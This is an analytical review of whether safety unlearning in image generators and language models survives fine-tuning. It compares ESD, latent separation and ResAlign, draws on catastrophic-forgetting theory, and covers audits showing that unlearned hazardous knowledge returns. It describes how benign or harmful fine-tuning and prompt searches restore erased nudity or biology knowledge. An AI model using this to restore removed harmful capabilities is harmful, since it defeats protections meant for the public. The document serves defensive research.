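*Patronus* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that harmful fine-tuning broke ESD after about two iterations and another unlearning method, SafeGen, after about ten. Its own defence, which was trained against simulated attacks, withstood 500. The effect of an iteration depends on the learning rate and the number of images it uses, so these counts aren't directly comparable with those from other tests. But an attack that raises ESD's IP by only nine points in 20 steps seems mild by comparison, and it is certainly too short to show whether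 a defence prevents relearning or only delays it.

Pan and colleagues also tested a stronger version of their method, trained for 2,000 steps instead of 200 and on more data. Its IP was 0.70 per cent both before the attack and after 20 steps of it, 2.81 per cent after 100 and 3.52 per cent after 200. These percentages fit one, one, four and five harmful images out of 142. With such small counts, the rise could be due to chance, and the true rate after 200 steps is unlikely to be above about 8 per cent. This is the best result in the paper. An untreated version 1.4 scored 35 per cent on I2P nudity prompts without any attack.

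The result is hard to interpret for two reasons. Pan and colleagues don't report results for any other model after the same 200 steps, so we don't know how much harm this attack would have restored in ESD, for instance. They also don't report how the attack affected the model's other pictures. The model's FID (lower is better) was already 30.15 before the attack, against 14.44 for the original model and 17.65 for ESD. Its low IP may therefore partly reflect general damage, which would put off ordinary users as well as attackers.

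The standard version did well against a different kind of attack, which searches for unusual prompts that bring the nudity back without changing the weights. The search raised the success rate from 20 to 76 per cent against ESD, but only from 21 to 38 per cent against noise guidance. Noise guidance therefore resists unusual prompts much better than ESD does, but this doesn't show that the model is harder to retrain.

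### Two supposed signs of forgetting

Pan and colleagues cite two results as evidence of catastrophic forgetting. One came from attacks lasting from 1 to 100 steps. For most of this range, the treated model's average score on the second detector stayed around 0.5. At about 80 steps, the score suddenly dropped to around 0.4 in both variants, and image quality declined as well. They interpret the drop as the model abruptly forgetting what it knew, though they call it counterintuitive and say it needs more study.

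The drop at 80 steps is in the harmful images, which the model was training on at the time, whereas catastrophic forgetting would be expected to damage the clean ones. The equivalent in McCloskey and Cohen's experiment would be a network getting worse at the sums with a two while training on them.

A simpler explanation is that the fine-tuning was damaging the model. Training on a few images at a time can make a generator unstable, and a detector will find less nudity in badly degraded pictures. The decline in image quality at the same point supports this. The drop may also be partly due to chance, since the scores were already fluctuating before it. Both variants' scores could have dropped at a similar step because the variants were trained on the same images in the same order, if that is how Pan and colleagues ran the attack.

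Training an untreated model in the same way could have helped show whether the defence caused the drop in IP. If the untreated model's IP also dropped after 80 steps, the defence would not be the cause. Pan and colleagues compare their curves only with a fixed score for version 2.1. The stronger version's IP rose between 20 and 100 steps instead of dropping, although it started so close to zero that it had little room to fall.

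The other result concerns clean images, so it at least tests the right prediction. Pan and colleagues measured FID on ordinary captions before and after harmful fine-tuning:

| Model | FID before | FID after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 14.44 | 15.21 | 0.77 |
| ESD | 17.65 | 18.32 | 0.67 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with noise guidance | 19.27 | 21.98 | 2.71 |
| ESD with noise guidance | 19.39 | 23.09 | 3.70 |

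The attack also made the undefended model worse, so some of the damage has nothing to do with the defence. Subtracting that damage leaves an extra FID increase of about 1.9 for the treated Stable Diffusion model and 3.0 for the treated ESD model. If these differences are real, the treatment makes clean images more fragile, but greater latent distance is only one possible reason. The treatment had already raised the original model's FID by 4.83, more than the attack added afterwards, and may have left the weights in a state where any further training would do more damage. Pan and colleagues themselves suggest that their training had altered how the model handles clean data.

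The paper does report a useful control with two other measures of image quality. Fine-tuning the treated ESD models on clean images slightly raised an automatic score for visual appeal, by 0.07 for latent transformation and 0.03 for noise guidance. Fine-tuning on harmful images lowered it by 0.12 and 0.07 respectively. The content of the training data therefore seems to matter, as it should under the theory. But these changes are tiny relative to scores of around 6. The starting score for latent transformation also differs between this comparison (6.28) and another part of the paper (6.51) for what appears to be the same model, a gap nearly twice the largest of these changes.

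Even if forgetting caused both results, the model would still be of some use to an attacker. After the attack, the treated models could still generate clean images with a FID of 22 or 23, which is better than the stronger version's score before the attack.

### The retest

Li and colleagues tested latent separation under the name LCFDSD, an abbreviation of the original paper's title. They used the official code to apply each variant to an ESD model that had unlearned nudity, so any benefit from latent separation should show up as an improvement over ESD alone.

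They then fine-tuned the models on harmless images for 200 steps, ten times as many as in the standard attack by Pan and colleagues. One set of images, from DreamBench++, showed people and art styles. The other came from DiffusionDB, a collection of images that Stable Diffusion users had generated. The scores are averages over three runs and cover all 931 sexual prompts in I2P:

| Model | IP before | IP after DreamBench++ | IP after DiffusionDB | FID |
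|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.360 | – | – | 16.9 |
| ESD | 0.068 | 0.166 | 0.221 | 16.9 |
| ESD with noise guidance | 0.079 | 0.224 | 0.247 | 47.2 |
| ESD with latent transformation | 0.183 | 0.247 | 0.283 | 31.7 |
| ResAlign | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.069 | 18.2 |

Both variants did worse than ESD on every measure. Latent transformation's IP was nearly three times ESD's even before fine-tuning. The clean images were also worse, and noise guidance had an FID almost three times ESD's. ResAlign, the method Li and colleagues propose, had the lowest IP throughout and kept its FID close to the original model's.

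Latent transformation's IP rose by less than ESD's, by 0.063 against 0.098 after DreamBench++ and by 0.100 against 0.153 after DiffusionDB, but it started closer to the original model's 0.360 and so had less safety to lose. Dividing each rise by the starting distance to 0.360 gives a fairer comparison. By this measure, latent transformation lost 36 per cent of its safety after DreamBench++ and 57 per cent after DiffusionDB. ESD lost 34 and 52 per cent, noise guidance 52 and 60 per cent, and ResAlign 5 and 19 per cent. Latent separation did not slow the return of harmful output on this measure either.

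The defence replays clean images, and fine-tuning on clean images brought nudity back in ESD. This replay could therefore have undone some of ESD's unlearning before the test began, which may partly explain why latent transformation started at 0.183. Li and colleagues don't examine this possibility.

The retest calls for caution because Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had an interest in seeing the older one fail. Their I2P prompts also differ from the explicit ones in the original tests. According to an analysis they cite, only about 1.5 per cent of the full I2P list is overtly toxic, so the test mostly measures whether a model produces nudity that nobody clearly asked for. Li and colleagues counted only what NudeNet found, whereas Pan and colleagues also used Q16. Because of these differences, the 0.079 for noise guidance here cannot be compared with the 0.22 that Pan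 and colleagues report for the same combination. The comparison with ESD is less affected, because Li and colleagues tested it with the same prompts and detector.

The FID figures raise a more serious doubt. Pan and colleagues reported 19.4 for ESD with noise guidance, while Li and colleagues found 47.2. The two groups used different samples of captions, but their figures for the original model, 14.4 and 16.9, are too close for this to explain the gap. The retested models evidently differed from those in the original paper. The public code may have different default settings, or something may have gone wrong in the reproduction. If the code applied the treatment more heavily, the theory predicts more distance and so more resistance, which isn't what happened. If the training failed, the retest would not be a fair trial of the method. Either way, the released code would not give a defender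 the protection described in the paper.

Harmless images are a fair test of a defence against harmful fine-tuning, because an attacker can choose any training data, including paintings and photographs of people. If 200 steps on such images restore more than half of the lost nudity, the attacker has a working method and doesn't need to collect illegal or explicit material. Pan and colleagues never promised safety after benign fine-tuning, however, and they measured only image quality when they tested it.

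Li and colleagues also tested contaminated data by replacing varying proportions of the harmless images, up to 100 per cent, with explicit ones from the attack set that Pan and colleagues had used. For most of the competing methods, IP approached the original model's level once a fifth or more of the images were harmful. ResAlign's IP also rose, but it stayed lower at every proportion. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned ResAlign on harmful images alone and rewarded it for moving away from its released weights. Its IP reached 0.24, two thirds of the original model's, which they describe as similar to the result of ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that perfect resistance to harmful data is very difficult and may be impossible.

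### Training against simulated fine-tuning

ResAlign tries to prevent relearning by simulating it while the defender is still training the model. It repeatedly copies the model, fine-tunes the copy, measures how much harmful ability has returned, and adjusts the original weights so that less returns the next time.

The hard part is working out how to change the original weights. The defender needs to know how a small change in the starting weights $\theta$ would affect the harm at the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\mathrm{FT}}$. Tracing this effect back through every step of fine-tuning takes so much memory that Li and colleagues could manage only three steps on a large graphics processor. They use an approximation instead, and treat the fine-tuned weights as the solution to a single problem:

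$$\theta_{\mathrm{FT}} = \arg\min_{\theta'}\; L_{\mathrm{FT}}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{FT}}$ is the loss on the fine-tuning data, and the second term keeps the solution near the starting point. The constant $\gamma$ sets how loose this tie is. At the solution the slope of the whole expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\theta$, with $\gamma=1$ as in the paper, gives

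$$(I+A)\,g=\nabla H(\theta_{\mathrm{FT}})$$

where $H$ is again the model's harmfulness, $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_{\mathrm{FT}}$ at the fine-tuned weights, and $g$ is the gradient the defender wants. ResAlign finds $g$ by starting at zero and repeatedly replacing it with $\nabla H(\theta_{\mathrm{FT}})-A\,g$. Five rounds are usually enough.

In a model with a single weight, if the slope of the harm is 1 and the curvature $A$ is 0.25, the exact answer is $1/1.25=0.8$. The five rounds give 1, 0.75, 0.813, 0.797 and 0.801. A larger curvature would give a smaller answer. If the fine-tuning loss has a sharp minimum, the weights end up near it from almost any starting point, so the defender's choice of starting point makes little difference.

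The approximation assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, which is more reasonable for a benign user than for an attacker. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may be less accurate when the changes are large.

Rehearsing one kind of fine-tuning could produce a model that resists only that kind. ResAlign therefore varies the training images, the learning rate, the optimiser, the number of steps (5 to 30) and whether it uses full fine-tuning or low-rank adaptation. This variety mattered more than the gradient calculation. With neither, IP after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ was 0.227. The gradient calculation alone reduced it to 0.183, varying the images as well reduced it to 0.032, and also varying the other settings reduced it to 0.019. IP stayed low in tests of up to 500 steps on harmless data, far more than the 30 used in rehearsal.

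The rehearsals gave ResAlign an advantage in the comparison with latent separation. Some of its training images came from prompts in DiffusionDB, the source of one of the two test sets. Li and colleagues checked that no example appeared in both, but ResAlign, unlike the other methods, had still trained on similar material. That similarity can't fully explain ResAlign's low IP, which was even lower after fine-tuning on DreamBench++. ResAlign also did better than two other methods that rehearse fine-tuning, including the one in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, which is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage related clean abilities.

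Li and colleagues suggest that ResAlign works by moving the model to a flatter region, where small changes in the weights have little effect on harmful output. If fine-tuning changes the $d$ weights by a small random amount of overall size $\sigma$, the expected increase in harm is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2 H(\theta)\big)$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, adds up the curvature of the harm in every direction. Reducing the curvature reduces the expected increase. The slope of $H$ is missing from the formula because random changes go uphill as often as downhill, and the two cancel on average. Harmful fine-tuning isn't random, since every step aims to restore the harmful images. The slope then matters most, and a small total curvature offers no guarantee against it. This fits the results: ResAlign resisted harmless images much better than harmful ones.

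### Later benchmarks

The retest by Li and colleagues appears to be the only independent trial of latent separation on image generators. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures whether safety survives benign fine-tuning. It covers eleven unlearning methods, including ESD, but not latent separation or ResAlign.

The full fine-tuning also involves far more training, with 10 to 20 passes over at least 1,000 images. The model therefore processes at least 10,000 images, compared with 200 in the retest. Alam and colleagues found that safety often deteriorated while image quality improved. FID improved for all eleven methods, with the largest gains for those that had damaged image quality most. An attacker whose copy of a model has lost image quality could probably restore much of that quality in the same way, which further weakens the idea that damage to clean images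 would discourage an attack.

The benchmark's robustness scores are useful mainly for ranking. Under the published formula, a model whose harmfulness doesn't change scores 0.5, and a higher score means that it became safer. If the published safety scores are the starting point, some of the reported robustness scores would require harmfulness to fall below zero. In the ranking, which may itself be unreliable, a method called RECE came first after full fine-tuning on general images, and AdvUnlearn, a method designed to withstand adversarial prompts, came second to last.

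Other researchers have noted that such tests are rare. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) observes that existing methods are designed mainly to remove a concept and preserve everything else, with little attention to whether the removal lasts. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the same criticism, specifically about whether the removal survives benign fine-tuning.

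Li and colleagues also tested RECE separately on the same two sets of harmless images. RECE's IP rose from 0.043 to 0.074 after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and to 0.116 after DiffusionDB. Those scores are less than half of what either variant of latent separation reached, even though RECE, unlike ResAlign, doesn't simulate fine-tuning.

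## Does moving two kinds of data apart make a network forget more?

The retest may have gone badly because of the code, but research on forgetting gives a more basic reason to doubt latent separation. Pan and colleagues assume that a network forgets more when clean and harmful data are further apart. Most of the evidence on internal representations suggests the opposite, that overlap causes forgetting and separation protects old knowledge. The assumption can still hold in a model whose outputs for the two kinds of data have moved apart while its internal representations still overlap.

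### Overlap as the cause of forgetting

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that overlap between representations directly causes forgetting. A look-up table stores each item separately, so adding an item can't disturb the others, but the table can't generalise to items it doesn't contain. A standard network spreads every item over all its hidden units, which lets it generalise to new items but also causes new learning to disturb the old.

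French measured the overlap of two items by taking the smaller of their two activations at each hidden unit and averaging the results. If one item produces the activations (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and another (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the smaller values are 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the overlap is 0.3. Items that use entirely different units have an overlap of zero and don't interfere, because the training rule barely changes the connections of an inactive unit.

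French then reduced the overlap by "sharpening", which made the most active hidden units slightly more active at each training step and the rest slightly less. French trained a network with eight hidden units on eleven associations, then on a twelfth, and counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven. An ordinary network needed 330 cycles on average. Sharpening one unit reduced this to 81, and sharpening two reduced it to 53. With four sharpened units, the overlap was high again and the benefit disappeared.

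Keeping the representations apart made the old association about six times quicker to recover, which is a problem for a defender. The old association is like harmful images that a model learned in its original training and lost when the defender trained it on something else. The comparison isn't exact, because French separated the representations while the network was first learning the items, whereas a defender starts with a model that is already trained.

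French's later review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, found that almost all the early remedies for forgetting reduced overlap. Some recoded the inputs to make them closer to orthogonal (at right angles to each other). In a model called ALCOVE, each hidden unit responded only to inputs near its own position, so learning an input far from anything familiar changed the old weights little. These remedies usually made networks generalise less well. Researchers thus spent a decade moving data apart to prevent forgetting, which latent separation is supposed to cause.

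### A linear example

A model with fixed features shows where overlap enters the calculation. Let $h$ be the feature vector of a harmful input and $c$ that of a clean one, both of length 1. The model's output is the product of the feature vector and the weights, $\theta\cdot h$ or $\theta\cdot c$. Suppose the harmful output is off by $e$ from what the attacker wants. Gradient descent on that input moves the weights only in the direction of $h$, so by the time it has removed the error, the weights have changed by

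$$\Delta\theta = e\,h$$

and the clean output has changed by

$$c\cdot\Delta\theta = e\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two feature vectors. At a cosine of 0.8, the clean output shifts by $0.8e$. At a cosine of 0, it doesn't move.

Moving harmful data "away" can mean two things in this model, with opposite effects. If the output for harmful prompts moves away from real harmful images, $e$ grows. Raising $e$ from 5 to 10 at a cosine of 0.8 increases the clean damage from 4 to 8. If the features move apart instead, the cosine shrinks. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.4 with $e$ at 5 reduces the damage from 4 to 2. The contrastive loss of Pan and colleagues acts on the output, so it could increase forgetting if the features stay entangled.

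Moving features further apart doesn't always reduce interference. Two vectors of length 1 are 1.41 apart when they are orthogonal and 2 apart when they point in opposite directions. In the second case the cosine is −1, and fitting the harmful input shifts the clean output by the full $e$. A loss that only rewarded distance could push features past 90°, the angle at which interference vanishes.

The clean features don't affect how fast the attacker learns. If each step removes 10 per cent of the remaining error, the harmful error after $n$ steps is $0.9^n e$, whatever the value of $c$. As in the earlier one-weight example, doubling the initial error adds only a few steps, here about seven.

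Overlap does slow down an attacker who wants to keep the clean output intact. If the attacker trains on both inputs at once with the same step size, the harmful error at a cosine of 0.8 becomes

$$\frac{e}{2}\left(0.82^n+0.98^n\right)$$

which takes about 80 steps to fall to a tenth of its initial value. With orthogonal features it takes 22. A defender who managed to separate the features would make this attack more than three times faster.

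In real networks, features change during training, so data that start out separate may come to overlap, and all inputs pass through the same early layers. The example also has only one input of each kind. With thousands of each, a small network may not have enough dimensions to keep harmful and clean data orthogonal.

Fixed features are still a reasonable first approximation for some networks. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained several kinds of image classifier on five classes of pictures and then on five others. The early layers hardly changed during the second task. When the experimenters reset the last layers to their earlier state, accuracy on the first task rose considerably. They therefore analysed a model in which only the final layer keeps learning, and proved that one training step changes the output for an old input $x$ by at most

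$$\eta\,\lVert\Theta(x)\rVert\,\Big\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\Big\rVert$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\Theta(x)$ lists the overlaps between the features of $x$ and those of the new training examples, and the last factor measures how strongly the new loss drives changes in the outputs. If the overlaps are all zero, training on the new examples causes no forgetting.

### Why forgetting often peaks in the middle

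Forgetting depends on both how much the two tasks' representations overlap and how much the network has to change to learn the new task. If the new task is identical to the old one, the overlap is complete, but the network already gives the right answers, so nothing needs to change. As the tasks become less alike, the required change grows while the overlap shrinks, so forgetting is often greatest when the tasks are moderately similar.

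Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, worked this out exactly for linear models. They assume that some set of weights solves both tasks, which is plausible for image generators, since the original Stable Diffusion could draw both clean and harmful images. If a single angle $\varphi$ separates the two tasks and the model learns each of them once, the loss on the first task can reach

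$$\sin^2\varphi\,\cos^2\varphi$$

When each task has only one input, the sine of the angle between the two inputs gives the error that remains on the new task after the network learns the old one. The cosine gives the share of the correction that also changes the old task's output. Forgetting is greatest at 45 degrees, where it is 0.25. It is about 0.03 at 10 or 80 degrees, and zero at 0 and 90.

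After ten rounds of alternating between the two tasks, the worst possible loss falls to about 0.02, at about 13 degrees. An attacker who alternated between harmful and clean images could therefore repair most of the damage in a model of this kind.

Networks that learn their own features show a similar peak in forgetting. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) trained a small "student" network to imitate one fixed "teacher" network and then another. They varied the overlap between the teachers' weights from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical). The student forgot the first teacher most at intermediate overlap and relatively little at either extreme.

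Ramasesh and colleagues found two results that seem to contradict each other. When a classifier first learned to tell two objects apart, such as ships and trucks, a second task with other objects caused less forgetting than one with animals. But when it first learned two animals and two objects together, a second task with objects made it forget more about the objects than about the animals. Their explanation is that training on objects alone didn't teach the first classifier to represent animals and objects differently, so it represented all the tasks fairly similarly, whereas training on both taught the second classifier to separate them, which protected what it had learned about the animals.

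They tested this by giving a two-class network a third category, "other", filled with assorted pictures. The extra category encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it forgot less when it later learned some of them. This is probably the closest experiment to latent separation in the literature on forgetting. In another test, they blended images and labels from the two tasks in varying proportions, and forgetting was worst for intermediate blends.

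Very similar tasks cause little forgetting in these experiments because their correct answers largely agree. A defence that attaches displaced targets to harmful prompts makes the answers disagree, so harmful fine-tuning can require a large change even where the representations overlap almost completely. The peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity therefore doesn't mean that a defender should aim for intermediate similarity.

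### Can clean training erase a harmful ability?

Pan and colleagues also expect harmful ability to fade while the defender trains the model on clean images. This fading, too, requires the clean and harmful features to overlap. In the linear example, training on a clean input changes the harmful output by the clean error times the same cosine, so if the features are orthogonal, no amount of clean training will affect the harmful ability.

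The best evidence that such fading happens comes from language models. In *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on a mixture in which half the examples were unsafe and the rest were safe examples or ordinary tasks such as question answering, then on safe examples alone. They measured forgetting by comparing each model's answers, word by word, with those in the mixture before and after the safe training. LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion weights, forgot the unsafe examples much more than the others, whether they were biased, toxic or otherwise harmful.

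The unsafe examples weren't far from the safe ones, so this result is weaker evidence than it first appears that harmful data are especially easy to forget. In the bias data, a question gives too little information to support an answer, so the correct reply is "unknown". Zhao and colleagues made unsafe examples by replacing that reply with a stereotype. The safe and unsafe versions share the same kind of question but have conflicting answers, which in the linear example means a high cosine and a large $e$.

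Another result supports this reading. When the safe examples concerned a different kind of harm from the unsafe ones, the model forgot unsafe examples and ordinary tasks at about the same rate. The effect was absent in the smallest model, a GPT-2 with 334 million weights, and grew stronger in larger ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that small models are worse at distinguishing examples by meaning.

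If this also applies to image generators, a defender should replay clean images that closely resemble the harmful ones, such as clothed people in similar poses, because landscapes would interfere too little.

Zhao and colleagues used selective forgetting to build a filter called ForgetFilter. It trains a copy of the model on the suspect data and then on safe data, and discards every example whose forgetting score exceeds 0.1. The original model then trains on the remaining examples. On the bias data, training on the unfiltered mixture raised the bias score from 0 to 0.57. With the filter, the score reached only 0.08 and question-answering performance was slightly better. This could help a company that fine-tunes models on data supplied by its customers, but not a defender who has released the weights.

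### Is a distant task harder to learn?

Resistance to harmful fine-tuning depends on how easily the model learns the new task, which research on forgetting usually treats as a separate question. Lee and colleagues measured both forgetting and learning. Just after the switch to the second teacher, students learned faster if the two teachers were similar. Then every student's progress stalled. Only students whose second teacher was nearly orthogonal to the first got past this plateau and learned the second teacher almost perfectly. They were almost as good at learning it as an untrained student.

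Distance therefore delayed learning at first and helped it later. A defence based on distance could look strong over 20 steps of fine-tuning and fail over a longer attack. However, these networks are tiny, with two hidden units, and the student received a new set of output weights for the second task. An attacker on Stable Diffusion also has a large advantage the student lacked, because the model could once draw the harmful images.

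Zhao and colleagues tested relearning by alternating sessions of 2,000 steps on the mixed data and on safe data. Each safe session removed the bias, but it returned immediately when training on the mixed data resumed, and it grew worse in the long run. So the model easily relearned even the examples it had forgotten most readily.

More encouraging evidence comes from an anonymous conference submission, *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, which examines whether safety training lasts longer if its examples differ from the data used for later fine-tuning. The experimenters trained Llama-2 models to refuse harmful requests, using the safety examples whose representations were most similar to the fine-tuning data, the least similar ones, or a random selection. They then fine-tuned each model and recorded the percentage of unsafe answers. With 5,000 safety examples, the results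 were:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Harmful requests and answers | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | General instructions | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | Chat summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | Harmful requests and answers | 80.7 | 78.3 | 76.3 |
| Llama-2 13B | General instructions | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
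| Llama-2 13B | Chat summaries | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |

The least similar examples gave the lowest score in five of the six rows, but most of the gaps are small. The percentages seem to be out of 300 answers, which would make the standard error of a difference about four points. Only the ten-point gap for chat summaries on the larger model is clearly bigger than that. Some of that gap may have existed before fine-tuning, when the larger models averaged 16.7 per cent unsafe answers with the most similar examples and 10.3 per cent with the least similar.

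These results fit the classical account of overlap. When a model is fine-tuned later, refusing harmful requests is the old task, and separation protects it when the new data are unlike the requests the model learned to refuse. Internal separation might therefore make a defence more durable against benign fine-tuning, though Pan and colleagues had a different aim.

An attacker who fine-tunes on harmful requests trains on the same kind of input that the defender used to teach the safe response. The attack therefore overlaps heavily with the defence, however far harmful requests are from clean data. So the smaller model gained no protection against purely harmful fine-tuning. The larger one gained about four points, but more than three quarters of its answers were still unsafe.

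### When does harmful fine-tuning damage clean images?

Some research does support the assumption that more distance means more forgetting. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that the answer depends on how much spare capacity the model has. They studied a linear model that learned one task and then a version of it with some of the input dimensions randomly rotated. If $\alpha$ is the rotated fraction, the worst-case forgetting in a model with abundant spare capacity is, on average over rotations and in suitable units,

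$$\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$$

which peaks when half the dimensions are rotated and vanishes at both extremes. In a model with only just enough capacity for the task, it is $2\alpha$, so the least similar task does the most damage.

The difference comes from the geometry of random directions. In a space of $p$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt p$ in absolute value. That is 0.01 in ten thousand dimensions, where unrelated tasks barely overlap, but about 0.7 in two dimensions, where they overlap heavily.

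Goldfarb and colleagues saw a weaker form of the same pattern in neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They made new tasks by shuffling the pixels in a central square of each 28-by-28 image. In a network with 400 units per layer, forgetting was worst when the square was between 16 and 24 pixels wide. With 20 units per layer, the peak was less pronounced, and shuffling the whole image caused about as much forgetting as shuffling part of it.

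A large image generator could resemble either case. It has far more weights than it would need to learn an attacker's few hundred images, but those weights also store what it learned from an enormous range of other pictures.

*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports that a network forgot steadily more as a later task shared fewer classes with the first, with four other tasks in between. The paper's theory gives upper limits on forgetting that never fall as tasks become less alike. However, dissimilarity here is measured by counting unshared classes, and two tasks with no classes in common may still rely on the same internal features.

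Other ways of measuring distance give mixed results. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) compares tasks by the distance between their optimal weights. With two tasks, forgetting increases with that distance. With four tasks, greater distance between the first two can reduce forgetting if both use features that the last two don't. Knowing that clean and harmful data are "far apart" therefore lets us predict little about forgetting unless we also know what the distance measures.

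With latent separation, clean images are most at risk when the attack has to change the model's output a great deal, the model's internal features for clean and harmful images still overlap, and the attacker trains only on harmful images. This could explain the FID increases that Pan and colleagues measured after harmful fine-tuning, if the outputs had moved but the features had stayed much the same. Limited capacity would make the damage worse.

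Even then, an attacker can keep an untouched copy of the model for clean images. The forgetting would be a real obstacle only if it destroyed abilities also needed to make harmful images, such as drawing a convincing human body, but training on harmful images exercises those abilities.

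## Why does unlearned knowledge come back so quickly?

A network can stop giving the right answers while most of what it learned is still in its weights. A little training then brings the answers back faster than the network could have learned them from scratch. Researchers saw this in small networks in 1989, and since 2024 they have found it in audits of unlearned language models and image generators. This is a problem for any defence built on forgetting, because the sudden losses that look most impressive in a test can be the easiest to undo.

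### Savings

Psychologists use "savings" to mean the advantage that earlier learning gives someone relearning forgotten material. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, looked for savings in a copy of McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network. After forty rounds of training on sums with a two, the network got only two of the sixteen sums with a one right (12.5 per cent). Three rounds of retraining brought it back to 86.3 per cent, and five rounds to 97.5 per cent.

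Fast recovery doesn't prove that any knowledge survived, because the sums are easy and the network might have learned them just as fast from scratch. Hetherington and Seidenberg therefore mixed the old sums with sums involving a three, which were new to the network. It did about equally well on both for the first five rounds, but over 25 rounds it made significantly fewer errors on the old sums. An untrained network that learned the same mixture found the two kinds equally hard, so this modest gap must have come from the earlier training, which makes it better evidence of savings than the large early jump.

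### Why relearning a part restores the rest

Retraining on some forgotten items can also bring back others that are not in the new training data. Atkins and Murre (1998) studied this effect in neural networks in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*. In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) compared it to relearning a few words of a forgotten language and finding that other words return too. They proved that the effect is a necessary consequence of distributed storage, in which each association is spread over many shared weights.

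In a linear network, relearning a few forgotten associations brings the weights closer to their original values, where every association was correct. If the weights are treated as a point in space, forgetting moves them away from the original point in a random direction. Gradient descent on a few of the associations then moves them to the nearest point where those few are correct again. The original point also satisfies those few, so this step removes part of the displacement and adds none.

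Suppose the original weights are $(2,1)$ and the network has learned two inputs, $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0.6,0.8)$. The correct output is 2 for both. Forgetting moves the weights to $(5,2)$, which gives errors of 3 and 2.6. Training on $a$ alone moves them to $(2,2)$. The error on $b$ falls to 0.8, although $b$ was not in the training data. An unlucky displacement can have the opposite effect, but on average over all directions the squared error on $b$ shrinks by the factor

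$$1-\cos^2\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the inputs. The cosine here is 0.6, so the average reduction is 36 per cent. At a right angle there is no reduction. The overlap that allows new training to damage old knowledge also allows partial retraining to repair it.

The effect also depends on how the network forgot. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) found that it reverses if the weights shrink towards zero instead of drifting, so that relearning some associations makes the others worse. If the weights reach zero, the network is no different from one that never learned, and training on $a$ pushes the output for $b$ in a direction unrelated to its correct answer. Unlearning methods neither shrink all the weights nor move them at random, so we can't conclude from these proofs what happens to a large model.

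### Audits of language models

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used the partial relearning design described earlier to audit three unlearning methods on Llama 3, a model with eight billion weights. They retrained the model on 628 unlearned facts and tested it on another 157. The methods were gradient ascent with a clean-data term, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations for harmful text.

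On facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining was at least 88 per cent of what the original model reached after the same retraining. Retraining still restored much of the unlearned knowledge even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on clean questions fell to 25 per cent.

The results were different for random birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning. Two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35 per cent. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy, and a model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent after the same retraining. The two methods may therefore have removed most of this knowledge. Benchmarks like TOFU, in which a model learns invented facts and then unlearns them, probably make unlearning look more durable than it would be for hazardous knowledge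 from pretraining.

Deeb and Roger also checked whether the audit can find knowledge that is certainly there. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half, which left the weights that stored the facts untouched. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83. A high recovery rate is good evidence that knowledge remained, but a low one doesn't prove that it has gone, because unlearning could have hidden each fact in a different part of the network, where the audit could miss it.

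An attacker may be able to restore unlearned knowledge without having any of the unlearned facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) removed hazardous biology from Zephyr, a seven-billion-weight model, and then fine-tuned it on general passages based on public articles. They made sure the passages contained no direct answers to the test questions. In one version, unlearning by gradient ascent lowered the average score of the model's answers, as judged by another language model, from 5.92 to 1.67 on a ten-point scale. Fine-tuning on the passages raised it to 5.2. Some of the gain may reflect restored fluency, since at least some of the unlearned model's answers were close to gibberish.

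A toy experiment in the same paper avoids that ambiguity. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared together. They then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, and fine-tuned it on text that always stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, the model supplied "Mark" in every test after 17 steps. With three appearances it did so in 23 per cent of tests, and with one it never did. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had not removed the association between them.

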